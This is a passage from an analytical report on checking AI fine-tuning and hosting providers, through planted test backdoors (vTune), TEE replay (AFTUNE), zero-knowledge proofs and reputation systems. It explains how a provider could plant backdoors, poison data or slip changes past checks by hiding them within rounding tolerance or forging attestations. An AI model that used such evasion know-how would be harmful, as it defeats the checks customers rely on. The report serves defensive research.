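Zhang and colleagues propose a much cheaper test, called vTune, which requires no records from the provider. The customer plants a harmless backdoor of its own:

1. It uses another language model to write two unusual phrases that suit the subject of the data, a trigger and a response.
2. It copies some of its examples, adds the trigger to the end of each question and the response to the start of each answer, and mixes the copies into the data. They make up less than 1% of the total.
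3. After the training, it sends the model questions that end with the trigger and counts how many answers contain the response phrase.

A model that has never seen the data is very unlikely to produce the phrase. If it does so with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing the phrase in at least *F* of *n* answers is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *F* to *n*,

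where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *n*. If *p* is one in a million and the phrase appears in five of ten answers, the chance of a coincidence is about 2.5 × 10^−28. Zhang and colleagues obtained values of around 10^−40 in their experiments.

Tests of vTune covered several models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma. vTune added about 1% to the provider's work and did not make the models worse at their actual tasks. Across 100 prompts without the trigger, the response phrase never appeared.

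These tiny probabilities show only whether the model learned from the customer's data at all. Jin and colleagues object that vTune catches only a provider that entirely skips the fine-tuning and returns the base model. Zhang and colleagues also considered partial training, and report that vTune withstood the attacks they tried.

The objection is still convincing for shortened training. The customer scatters the test examples throughout the data, so a provider that makes one pass instead of three, or uses half the examples, still trains on many of them, and the model may well learn the phrase. A provider that starts from a weaker base model or adds poisoned examples can also pass the test. The test also assumes that the provider cannot pick out the planted examples. Its great advantage is that a customer can use it with any fine-tuning service without asking permission.

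### Recording and replaying blocks

AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, records the training in detail while keeping the weights secret from the customer. It divides a job into blocks by model layer and training step. One block might cover four neighbouring layers during eight consecutive steps.

The provider records data only at the edges of each block. For every step, it saves the activations that enter and leave the four layers and the gradients that pass back through them. Before and after the eight steps, it also saves the weights and the optimizer state (running averages that some training methods keep for each weight). A checker can recompute everything inside the block from these records. The provider stores the data and sends the customer the hashes.

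The customer then chooses which blocks to check. A program in a TEE on the provider's side loads the stored data for a block, compares it with the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports only whether the results agree. AFTUNE needs only an ordinary processor with a TEE for these checks, and the training runs on unprotected GPUs. PAL\*M, described earlier, runs the whole job on protected processors and GPUs. In AFTUNE's experiments, a TEE with 16 gigabytes of memory was enough to check one block at a time.

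The customer should wait until training is over before it starts checking. If it starts earlier, the provider can see when the TEE is busy and may be able to guess which blocks the customer tends to leave unchecked.

Jin and colleagues measured the costs on two language models, each trained on 2,048 examples.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Stored data | Time to replay one block |
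|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

Larger blocks have fewer edges to hash and store, but each block takes longer to replay. The table shows results for SGD, a simple training method with little optimizer state. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, and using it raised the extra time for Llama with medium-sized blocks from 21% to 33%.

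Storage may be the greater obstacle, because it grows in proportion to the length of the job. To fine-tune Qwen3-14B with medium-sized blocks on three passes over 100,000 examples of similar length, the provider would have to store about 30 terabytes until the audit.

### How many blocks to check

In the spot-check example from the first section, a customer who checks ten of 1,000 blocks has a 65% chance of catching a provider that spoiled 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if the provider spoiled just one. To have a 95% chance of finding that one block, the customer would need to check 950 blocks.

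Skipped training is easy to catch because it spoils many blocks. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider skips half the steps of the Llama job, checking 5% of the blocks gives a 99.3% chance of detection. A backdoor is harder to catch this way because a provider planting one will try to change as few blocks as possible.

One proposal is to check the blocks where a particular kind of tampering has to enter. Poisoned examples can enter only through the input blocks, which contain the model's first layers, and the customer already has hashes of its own data to compare with. If the provider replaces 10% of the examples in the Llama job, a random check of 20% of all blocks has a 36% chance of detecting it. Checking half as many blocks, all of them input blocks, raises the chance to 98%.

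However, this job is so short that a tenth of all its blocks amounts to about 85% of the input blocks. The method saves more when the poisoned examples affect many steps. One published attack used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would fill at least 22 of the smaller input blocks in AFTUNE. Checking a random tenth of the input blocks would then give a 90% chance of detection.

Similarly, a provider that substitutes a different model for whole steps has to change every layer, so the customer can check just one block per step. But targeting particular blocks does not help if the provider edits some weights directly, because it can do this in any layer at any step. If it changes 10% of the weights during a single step, the customer has to check half of all medium-sized blocks for a 50% chance of detecting the change.

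A very cautious customer can check everything, which for the Llama job means replaying at least 128 medium-sized blocks. This would take a single TEE about 1.7 hours, compared with 76 seconds for the recorded training. Several TEEs can share the work, and they do not occupy the provider's GPUs.

### Hiding a change within the tolerance

The TEE and the GPUs round differently, so AFTUNE has to allow for small differences, as proof-of-learning did. Jin and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest changes that could do harm. In training with 16-bit numbers, planting a backdoor or forcing a wrong answer to a chosen question required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. They also tried two published methods that plant backdoors by editing weights, and both caused large deviations in the affected blocks.

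AFTUNE can check the fine-tuned model's answers in the same way, but the tolerance for rounding differences is a problem there. With 16-bit numbers, some changes to the activations can alter an answer even though they are no larger than the rounding differences, so no threshold reliably separates the two. The attack is difficult but possible, because a provider would have to calculate such a change while the customer waits for the answer. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences are 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and Jin and colleagues regard 32-bit as the minimum precision for checking answers. This would be expensive for commercial services, which usually run at lower precision.

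The training result is reassuring, but it comes from experiments, not a proof. Jin and colleagues compare the total change an attacker needs with the rounding differences in individual blocks. They do not test a provider that lets tiny changes add up over hundreds of blocks.

AFTUNE also depends on the TEE. TEE.fail extracted an attestation key, and a provider that did the same could sign a report stating that every block had passed. Refereed delegation avoids this risk, but it requires several providers to hold the weights.

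### Zero-knowledge proofs for small adapters

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover every step of the training without a TEE. Proving changes to all the weights of a large model would take far too much computation, so current systems concentrate on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that trains only a small addition to the model. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. For an input *x*, the layer then computes

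*y* = (*W* + *BA*)*x*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so together they contain about 65,500 weights. The provider therefore trains less than 0.5% as many weights as it would if it trained *W* directly.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that all the calculations in a LoRA training step, including the gradients and the changes to LoRA's two matrices, were done correctly. Proving a step with a single example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds. A customer can check the proof in two to four seconds without learning anything about the weights.

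Liao and colleagues describe their system as about a thousand times slower than ordinary training. But in their figures for the smallest model, a training step takes 122 seconds with a proof and 0.89 seconds without one, which is about 137 times slower. Even at that rate, proving three passes over 100,000 examples, one example at a time, would take a single GPU more than 13 months. Checking all these proofs would take the customer about six and a half days, roughly twice as long as the training itself. The proofs therefore save the customer no time compared with repeating the training, but they let the customer check the work without having the weights.

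*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the proofs of all the training steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a customer can check in under 200 milliseconds. To tie the training to particular data and settings, the provider first publishes a hash of the starting model, a hash of the agreed settings and the root of a Merkle tree of the training examples. Each entry in the tree also covers the example's source and licence.

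A public seed can determine which examples belong to each batch, so the customer can work out the batches itself and the provider cannot choose convenient ones. If the selection must stay secret, the provider instead proves that every example came from the tree without revealing which ones it used. The proof can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum number of medical texts in each pass over the data. This is useful when someone other than the customer supplies the data.

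Akgül and colleagues report that proving a step took 16.8 seconds with a rank of 8 and 31.2 seconds with a rank of 16. Their standard batch has 64 examples, so their system appears to handle far more data per step than VeriLoRA while running several times faster. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving the three passes over 100,000 examples would take about 22 hours. But their description of the set-up does not name the base model, and without knowing its size, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the method.

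The provider also has to train with whole-number approximations, which slightly reduce quality. Akgül and colleagues found that they raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2–3%. In return, the proof rules out even a single skipped step or undeclared example, which spot checks would usually miss. It allows only small numerical errors that both sides agreed to accept.

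### Limits on how far the weights moved

A provider can also prove something about the result of the training without proving the training itself. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, consider the difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights, Δ = *W*\* − *W*₀. Their proofs show, without revealing either set of weights, that Δ stays within one of three limits for each part of the model:

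- **Size:** the square root of the sum of all squared changes is at most *ε*.
- **Rank:** the rank of Δ is at most *r*, as it would be after LoRA training with that rank.
- **Sparsity:** at most *k* weights have changed.

To prove a limit on rank, the provider writes the change as a sum of *r* simple products and encodes everything as polynomials. The customer then tests the equation at one random point, as in the previous section's proofs. Shang and colleagues also show that short proofs are possible only because these changes have a simple structure. Without it, under their strictest definition of security, proof length would have to grow in proportion to the number of weights.

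In a test on a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the combined proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The proof was 1.7 megabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the full list of changes. The prototype simulates some of the cryptography, so a finished system would have different running times.

In 500 trials of each kind, the checks rejected every rank-16 update that the provider presented as rank 8, and every update that altered 500 weights instead of the permitted 100. The evidence for the size check is less convincing. Shang and colleagues report that it rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times as large as permitted, but the threshold from their own formula is loose enough that most such updates should pass.

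A provider that does no training satisfies all three limits, because the weights have not changed. A provider that trains on the wrong data or fits a backdoor into an adapter of the permitted rank can also satisfy them. Shang and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee harmless behaviour. The method is better suited to a regulator that has approved a model and wants to know whether a later version contains only a limited adjustment.

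### Fingerprinting every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, return to recording and replaying, but greatly reduce the amount of data that the provider has to keep. Their software runs beside the training program and does the following at each step:

1. It hashes the training data and the optimizer state, and makes a short fingerprint of the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions.
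2. After the step, it makes new fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state.
3. It derives a random number from the record so far. In 1% of cases, this number triggers an immediate replay of the step, and the software compares the results.
4. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one.

The training program has to commit to its results before it can detect whether the software will replay the step. The random directions make it difficult to cheat by altering only a few weights, because a change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to affect many weights at once. The random checks are more likely to find a change that large.

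Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, their software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If 1% of updates are replayed, the software has a 95% chance of catching a provider that tampers with 299 updates. In the experiments, the software was almost certain to detect data tampering on the scale that earlier researchers had found necessary for an effective poisoning attack.

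The finished record also lets a customer check whether a particular text was in the training data. Earlier statistical tests could find evidence that a model had been trained on a text but could not reliably reveal undeclared data. Liu and Sharma's record covers every update, so a customer can use it to detect both missing and added texts.

The weak point of all these checks is that they run on the provider's own machine. AFTUNE uses a TEE to protect its checking program from the provider, whereas Liu and Sharma use obfuscated software. They scramble the code of a small virtual machine to make it hard to extract its secret keys or alter its behaviour, and they explicitly assume that the provider cannot do either.

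A provider with full control of the machine can study the obfuscated software for as long as it likes, and if it breaks the obfuscation, it can sign false records. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead, but they implemented obfuscation because it is faster. Obfuscation may be acceptable for their public leaderboard of research results, where cheating brings little money, but it is a weak basis for trusting an anonymous provider that has a financial reason to break the software.

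The method also does not suit customers who fine-tune a proprietary model through an API, because whoever checks the record needs the model's complete starting state, and the final weights to confirm that they belong to the record. The experiments covered training from scratch, and Liu and Sharma make no claim about a starting model that someone has already tampered with.

### When the agreed data is harmful

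All these methods check the provider's work against the agreement, but none can show that the agreed data was harmless. If the customer's dataset contains poisoned examples, an honest provider will train on them, every replayed block will match and every proof will be valid. The customer may have unknowingly copied these examples from a website or bought them from a supplier. A large dataset offers little protection. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of bad examples, regardless of how much clean data there is.

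The base model raises the same difficulty. AFTUNE requires the model's hash to be published before the contract, which rules out a special version for one customer, but not a backdoor already present in the version everyone gets. The customer therefore has to examine its data and test the base model separately.

If the fine-tuned model later misbehaves, the records can help establish who was responsible. A customer that kept hashes of its original dataset can show whether the harmful examples were already in it or someone added them during training.

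## When does reputation keep a provider honest?

A customer that discovers a provider has substituted a model or skipped training can stop buying and warn others. This threat requires no court or deposit, and it can work even when a judge could not follow the technical evidence. But it deters a provider only if the business the provider would lose is worth more than what it gains by cheating.

### The value of future business

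Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this threat alone is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces any promise, that sellers care only about money, and that buyers know who sold them what and tell one another everything. Under these assumptions, a seller that cheats one buyer loses all of them in the next period.

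AI customers often fail to notice cheating, so the calculation also has to include the probability of detection. Suppose a provider considers cheating for one month. Let *g* be its gain, *p* the probability that its customers find out and leave, and *V* the value of all its profits from next month on. The discount factor δ converts next month's money into today's, so a factor of 0.99 means that a dollar received in a month is worth 99 cents now. If the provider's monthly profit is π, it expects

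- π + δ*V* if it stays honest, and
- π + *g* + δ(1 − *p*)*V* if it cheats.

Honesty pays at least as well when

*g* ≤ δ*pV*.

If the profit is the same every month, *V* = π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ). A provider that earns $10,000 a month, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a future worth $1,000,000. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the right-hand side is 0.99 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $49,500. The threat of losing its customers deters the provider from any cheat worth up to $49,500 a month, almost five times its honest profit. The limit is the same if the provider plans to cheat every month until its customers notice.

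### Why customers have to pay a premium

Only profit above what the owners could earn elsewhere counts towards *V*. If competition pushes the price down to cost, *V* is zero and every cheat is profitable. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality, the only kind they can check before buying, and that nobody will supply anything better. Customers therefore have to pay more than the provider's costs to get honest work.

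Rearranging the condition gives the smallest monthly profit that keeps a provider honest:

π ≥ *g*(1 − δ)/(δ*p*).

Suppose a provider spends $100,000 a month on honest service and could save $20,000 by serving a smaller model. If the chance of detection is 5%, the provider needs a monthly profit of about $4,040 to have reason to stay honest, so customers have to pay roughly 4% above cost. If the chance is only 1%, the premium rises to about 20%. Better tests therefore reduce the price customers must pay for honest service, as well as catching more cheating.

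A higher price also makes cheating more attractive, because a cheating provider collects the premium too and can expand its sales. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium still deters cheating under most conditions. At an interest rate of 5% per period, it fails only if a cheating firm would increase its output by more than 20 times its honest output.

A premium attracts competitors. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms compete by spending on things they cannot resell, such as brand advertising, rather than by cutting prices, until the premium only repays this spending. A firm loses the whole investment if customers abandon it, so conspicuous spending of this kind is a sign that the firm intends to stay honest. GPUs serve this purpose poorly because a provider can sell them, or return them if it rents them by the hour.

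*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) draws a similar conclusion from a 1983 paper by Carl Shapiro. If building a good reputation costs money, the reputation must later earn at least that much back, and damaging it must cost more than cheating brings in.

### Slow detection, false alarms and short futures

Delayed detection weakens the threat mainly because the provider keeps cheating in the meantime. Suppose customers are certain to find out after *T* months. The provider from the example stays honest if its monthly gain from cheating is at most πδ^*T*/(1 − δ^*T*).

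| Months until customers find out | Largest monthly gain deterred |
|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 |
| 4 | $244,000 |
| 12 | $78,000 |
| 24 | $37,000 |

Long delays are realistic. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Together AI, a large hosting company, leaked customer prompts, most of them sent between 24 June and 14 July. The company disclosed the leak on 21 November. The leak was an accident, but customers would have been no quicker to notice if the provider had sold the same prompts.

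Even a low rate of false alarms can make reputation much less effective at deterring cheating. If customers also abandon an honest provider with a probability of 1% each month, the value of its future business falls from $1,000,000 to about $503,000. Staying honest then reduces its monthly chance of losing its customers from 5% to 1%, rather than to zero. Together, these effects cut the largest gain from cheating that reputation can deter from $49,500 to about $19,900.

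A provider that may soon close has little future business to lose. If the example provider has a 20% chance of going out of business each month, its future business is worth about $48,000, and the threat deters gains of only about $1,900. A provider that has decided to leave the market loses nothing by cheating in its last month. If customers know the date, they won't trust the provider in that month however it behaves in the month before, so it has no reputational reason to be honest in the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to earlier months. Customers who rely on reputation therefore have reason to watch a provider's finances as well as its answers.

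Klein and Leffler also make assumptions about buyers that favor reputation. They note that if buyers forget, talk to each other less or include many newcomers, a firm can gain more by cheating, so the premium needed to keep it honest rises. They also assume that a firm that cheats cannot return under a new name.

### What a good record was worth on eBay

Sellers with good records often charge more, but this may be partly because they write better descriptions or sell better goods. Resnick and colleagues separated the effect of reputation from these other explanations in the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an eBay dealer in vintage postcards with more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He also created seven seller identities with no ratings.

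Swanson put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his established identity and which to sell under a new one. The listings contained the same information in different layouts, and the two lots went on sale in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the experiment. Of the lots listed under his established identity, 63% sold, compared with 56% of those listed under new identities. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot.

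The effect was barely statistically significant. Some of it may also have come from former customers who remembered Swanson's service, since they made up a larger share of the bidders on his lots than on the new sellers' lots. Resnick and colleagues could not determine whether 8.1% was enough to deter cheating, because they did not know how much a dishonest seller could make per sale or how many times it could cheat before losing its reputation.

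In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new sellers and left one or two complaints about each. Swanson then sold another 35 pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair sold by a seller with complaints and the other by a seller without. The complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The sample was small, and the complaints were vague and came from accounts with no history, so buyers may have discounted them. But Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the total score on the listing page and never opened the details. Another study supports this explanation, finding that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

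Those buyers were ignoring useful information. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales went badly for those with a clean record, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier negative or neutral rating.

Ratings were also suspiciously favourable. About half of buyers left a rating, and only 1% of the ratings sellers received were negative. Buyers and sellers rated each other, so both had a reason to exchange praise. Buyers who complained also risked a complaint in return, which may have discouraged some from reporting bad experiences, although the experiment did not measure retaliation.

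Customer ratings would probably work even less well for AI providers, because their customers may not notice a defect as easily as a buyer notices a torn postcard. A customer who cannot distinguish a quantised model from the original will give both the same rating, so a useful record has to come from tests.

### Public scores from a model's maker

Moonshot AI began publishing such a record after users complained that its Kimi K2 model made mistakes in tool calls, the model's requests to use other software such as a search engine. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 test requests to each provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API, and the published results name every provider.

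The main score measures how well a provider agrees with the official API on when to call a tool. Precision is the share of the provider's tool calls for which the official API also made one, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the provider matched. The score combines them as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The official API's own results vary between runs. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service with the K2 Thinking model, the score averaged 76%, so it set the pass mark for other providers at 73%. In November 2025, two of 11 outside providers fell short. Novita narrowly missed with 72.2%, while Chutes scored 68.1% and made almost twice as many tool calls as the official API. For an earlier K2 model, with a pass mark of 80%, Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%.

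The second measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format. It varied from 83% to 100% for K2 Thinking and from 72% to 100% for the earlier model. A low score is weak evidence of cheating, because unmodified installations of vLLM and SGLang scored only 76% and 73% with the earlier model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of Kimi K2 with a corrected chat template, the file that formats a conversation the way the model expects. An honest provider with an old template could therefore lose customers because of a fault in a file it downloaded.

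Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells access to Kimi itself and is grading competitors against its own service. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI says it aims to help customers choose on performance, not only cost and speed, and also promotes its official API as a "major performance boost". Outsiders can check the scores because Moonshot has published the testing program and half of the questions. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* lets anyone run the comparison from a separate testing toolkit. However, a dishonest provider can learn to recognise the published questions.

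Moonshot has since released a broader set of six tests, including a long mathematics exam meant to expose damage from quantisation. In Kimi's announcement, Moonshot also promises a public leaderboard and offers providers early access to new models, so they can correct their settings before customers notice a fault. This should reduce the false alarms that make reputation less effective. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is practical for a model's maker but not for most customers.

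A good score covers only what the test measures. Fireworks AI passed the test for both models in November 2025, with every tool call in the correct format. A year later, Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported a security breach at the company.

### When a router chooses the provider

Many customers never compare providers, because a router does it for them. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes the company's default method. OpenRouter first favours providers without a significant outage in the last 30 seconds, then picks one of the cheapest of these at random, with probability proportional to 1/price². A provider that charges half as much as a rival therefore gets four times as many requests.

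This rule works against the premium that keeps providers honest. A provider that charged 8.1% extra for its reputation, as Swanson could on eBay, would get about 14% fewer requests than an equally reliable rival at the normal price. A provider that secretly serves a cheaper model can use part of the saving to lower its price and get more traffic. The rule penalises outages, which a router can easily detect, but not model substitution.

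A customer can switch off the router's price-based choice by specifying its own order of providers, according to *How OpenRouter Model Routing Works*. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, advises customers to vet particular providers and send requests only to those. If enough customers did this, a provider could again charge more for a good record, but each customer would have to do the checking it had hoped to leave to the router.

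### OpenRouter's response to the canary study

A router can also punish providers much more severely than any single customer can. On 22 November 2026, three days after Dragos published its canary study, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and taken the zero-data-retention label off 125 endpoints. The researchers had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter added others as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

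An endpoint can regain its status only after the provider gives appropriate assurances and passes validation. OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method to test providers continually, and is examining network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties. It set no specific conditions for the three removed companies and warned only generally that providers will have to meet rising standards.

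Withdrawing a label is a sensible penalty when the evidence is uncertain. It immediately protects customers who need confidentiality, and an innocent provider loses some business for a while instead of being permanently removed from the platform.

OpenRouter did not name the three companies it removed, and its announcement gives no reason. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that it had still not named them on 1 December. The announcement links to public statements from Novita, Phala and Together, but does not specify whether OpenRouter had removed any of them. It adds that some affected providers had published no statement and that OpenRouter was encouraging all of them to publish one.

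The penalty is smaller when some customers don't learn that a provider was removed. Suppose the provider in the first example earns 30% of its profit through OpenRouter and loses only that part, because its other customers never hear of the removal. The loss falls from $1,000,000 to $300,000, and the largest gain from cheating that it can deter falls from $49,500 to $14,850.

It also casts suspicion on innocent companies. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell which firm supplied bad goods, the whole industry loses sales, so each firm bears only part of the loss its cheating causes. Glama, another gateway to AI models, is an extreme case. Its operator wrote in a Hacker News discussion of the Kimi verifier that it had dropped all outside providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". If this is accurate, the honest providers lost Glama's business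 too.

Providers that disclose their own failures are at a disadvantage when others stay anonymous. Customers can hold the leak against Together because it published a detailed account, while a company that said nothing may escape notice. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* also describes a frank warning from Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models and told users of three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

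There are reasonable arguments for withholding names at first. The hosts that intruders had broken into were victims, though possibly careless ones, and OpenRouter needed their cooperation to investigate. An early accusation could also have been wrong. These arguments weaken once a router is confident enough to remove a company, because its customers elsewhere may still be sending it confidential data.

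### The router's own incentives

OpenRouter has its own reputation to protect. Rašić complains that unnamed providers broke their promises and left it holding the "reputational bag". A router is also well placed to police providers, because it can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, and a provider it removes loses all of their business at once.

But strict enforcement can hurt the router too. Rašić notes that OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models from over 80 providers. Removing a provider shortens that list, leaves fewer alternatives during an outage and may raise prices. Publicising a problem also draws attention to the router's choice of partners. A router that cares only about money will therefore overlook a bad provider if it gains more from the traffic than it expects to lose when its customers find out.

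The condition *g* ≤ δ*pV* also applies to the router, where *p* is the chance that somebody exposes its failure to check. OpenRouter acted on findings by outside researchers, some of whose evidence went back to July. Its own tests may find the next problem sooner, but customers will have to trust its account of the results unless it publishes them or lets outsiders repeat the tests.

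## What is left of reputation when providers can change their names?

Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating cannot return under another name. On an open network, anyone can join by creating an account or a cryptographic key, so a provider with a bad record can drop its identity and return under a new one. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) count this practice, called whitewashing, among the main threats to reputation systems. Another is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many different parties, often to praise itself.

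### How much a new name leaves at risk

In the previous section's example, with a 5% chance of detection and a discount factor of 0.99, the threat of losing all its customers deterred a provider earning $10,000 a month from any cheat worth up to $49,500 a month. Now suppose the provider can restore its standing under a new name for $20,000, perhaps by selling at a discount until it has customers again. Getting caught then costs it $20,000, and the largest gain that reputation can deter falls to

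0.99 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $990.

Better tests help only up to a point. Even if customers caught every cheat, the limit would be $19,800, just under the $20,000 a month that a provider saved in an earlier example by serving a smaller model. With a 5% chance of detection, a new name would have to cost about $404,000, or 40 months of profit, to deter that cheating, and an honest newcomer would have to pay the same amount.

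### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a community whose members can freely change names could avoid burdening honest newcomers. In their model, many players are paired at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full record of every name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and are replaced by newcomers.

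If nobody can change names, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. This fails when changing names is free, because a cheater can collect its payoff of 2, change its name and be trusted again as a newcomer. If the community threatened that everyone would cheat forever after a single offence, one slip or one malicious player would end all cooperation, and in a large population somebody slips in almost every round.

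A sturdier convention makes newcomers pay dues. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats. A cheater who changes names has to pay these dues again. If mistakes are rare, the veteran has to cheat with probability

*q* = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α))

to make a new name cost as much as a single cheat brings in. With α = 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, veterans cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 under fixed names.

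Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which veterans cheat newcomers. Veterans must expect to earn more than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under new names. Moving value from newcomers to veterans creates this gap with the least waste. A veteran who cheats a newcomer gains half of what the newcomer loses, but when newcomers have to start with small deals, nobody gains the value they forgo.

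Outside the model, newcomers can pay their dues by charging lower prices. Buyers on eBay would pay less to Swanson's new identities than to his established one, which fits this account. A new AI host would similarly have to undercut known competitors or accept small jobs first, which favours the companies already in the market. Dues probably need to be higher for AI services than in the model, where everyone sees every cheat. If customers notice only one cheat in twenty, dues have to be about twenty times as high.

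### Why nobody can simply count the names

In a Sybil attack, one provider uses many names at once, rather than one after another as in whitewashing. This defeats any safeguard that relies on several independent parties, such as refereed delegation, where a customer must hire at least one honest provider.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), examined how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers are really two parties. Without a trusted authority, it can only set them a task that one party could not do alone, or rely on the word of others. Both approaches fail under realistic conditions:

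- **Unequal resources.** If each name has to show the computing power of one GPU, a provider with 1,000 GPUs can pass as 1,000 providers.
- **Tests at different times.** If the network tests one name today and another tomorrow, a single GPU can pass both tests, and any number of later ones.
- **Vouching.** If ten accepted names can admit a new one, an attacker who controls ten can admit as many more as it likes.
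- **Uncoordinated testers.** If 1,000 honest members run their tests at different times and ten vouchers are enough, one weak machine can satisfy a separate group of ten each time and obtain 100 names.

Resource tests can exclude false names only if all members have nearly equal resources and the whole network tests everyone at the same moment, which Douceur considers unrealistic for a large system. The tests are still useful because each extra name requires more resources, but whoever owns the most machines can hold the most names. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate the attack completely, and adds that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that the authority issues one identity per party.

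### Mutual praise in EigenTrust

If a network cannot count names, it might still weigh the ratings that members give one another. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes such a method for file-sharing networks. Each member *i* subtracts the number of bad experiences it has had with member *j* from the number of good ones, sets a negative result to zero and divides by the sum of its results for all members. The result, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of its trust that *i* gives to *j*. Praising a friend a thousand times therefore gives that friend no larger a share than praising only that friend once.

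The opinions of trusted members count for more. The score *t*ₖ of member *k* is

*t*ₖ = (1 − *a*) Σⱼ *t*ⱼ*c*ⱼₖ + *ap*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is a share of trust that the network's designers assign in advance to a few members, and *a* is the weight of this assignment. A computer starts with rough scores and repeats the calculation until they settle.

In this example, provider X has served two honest members, A and B, who each give 90% of their trust to the other and 10% to X. X then creates a false member, Y, and X and Y give all their trust to each other. In the last two columns, *a* is 20% and the assigned trust is divided equally between A and B. In the last column, X has no false member and splits its trust between A and B.

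| Member | Score with no assigned trust | Score with assigned trust | Score if X is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 35.7% | 46.3% |
| B | 0% | 35.7% | 46.3% |
| X | about 50% | 15.9% | 7.4% |
| Y | about 50% | 12.7% | – |

Without assigned trust, X and Y end up with all the trust, because A and B pass them a little in each round and never get any back. Assigned trust prevents this, but X and Y still gain by praising each other. Doing so doubles X's score and gives Y 12.7% of the trust, even though Y has never served anyone.

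In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of bad downloads, even when up to 70% of the members colluded. It also counts negative results as zero, so a newcomer starts no better off than a member with a terrible record, which removes one motive for whitewashing. But the method still relies on a small central authority, the members trusted in advance. Kamvar and colleagues call these members essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, because a single colluder among them would undermine the scores.

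### Which scores resist false names

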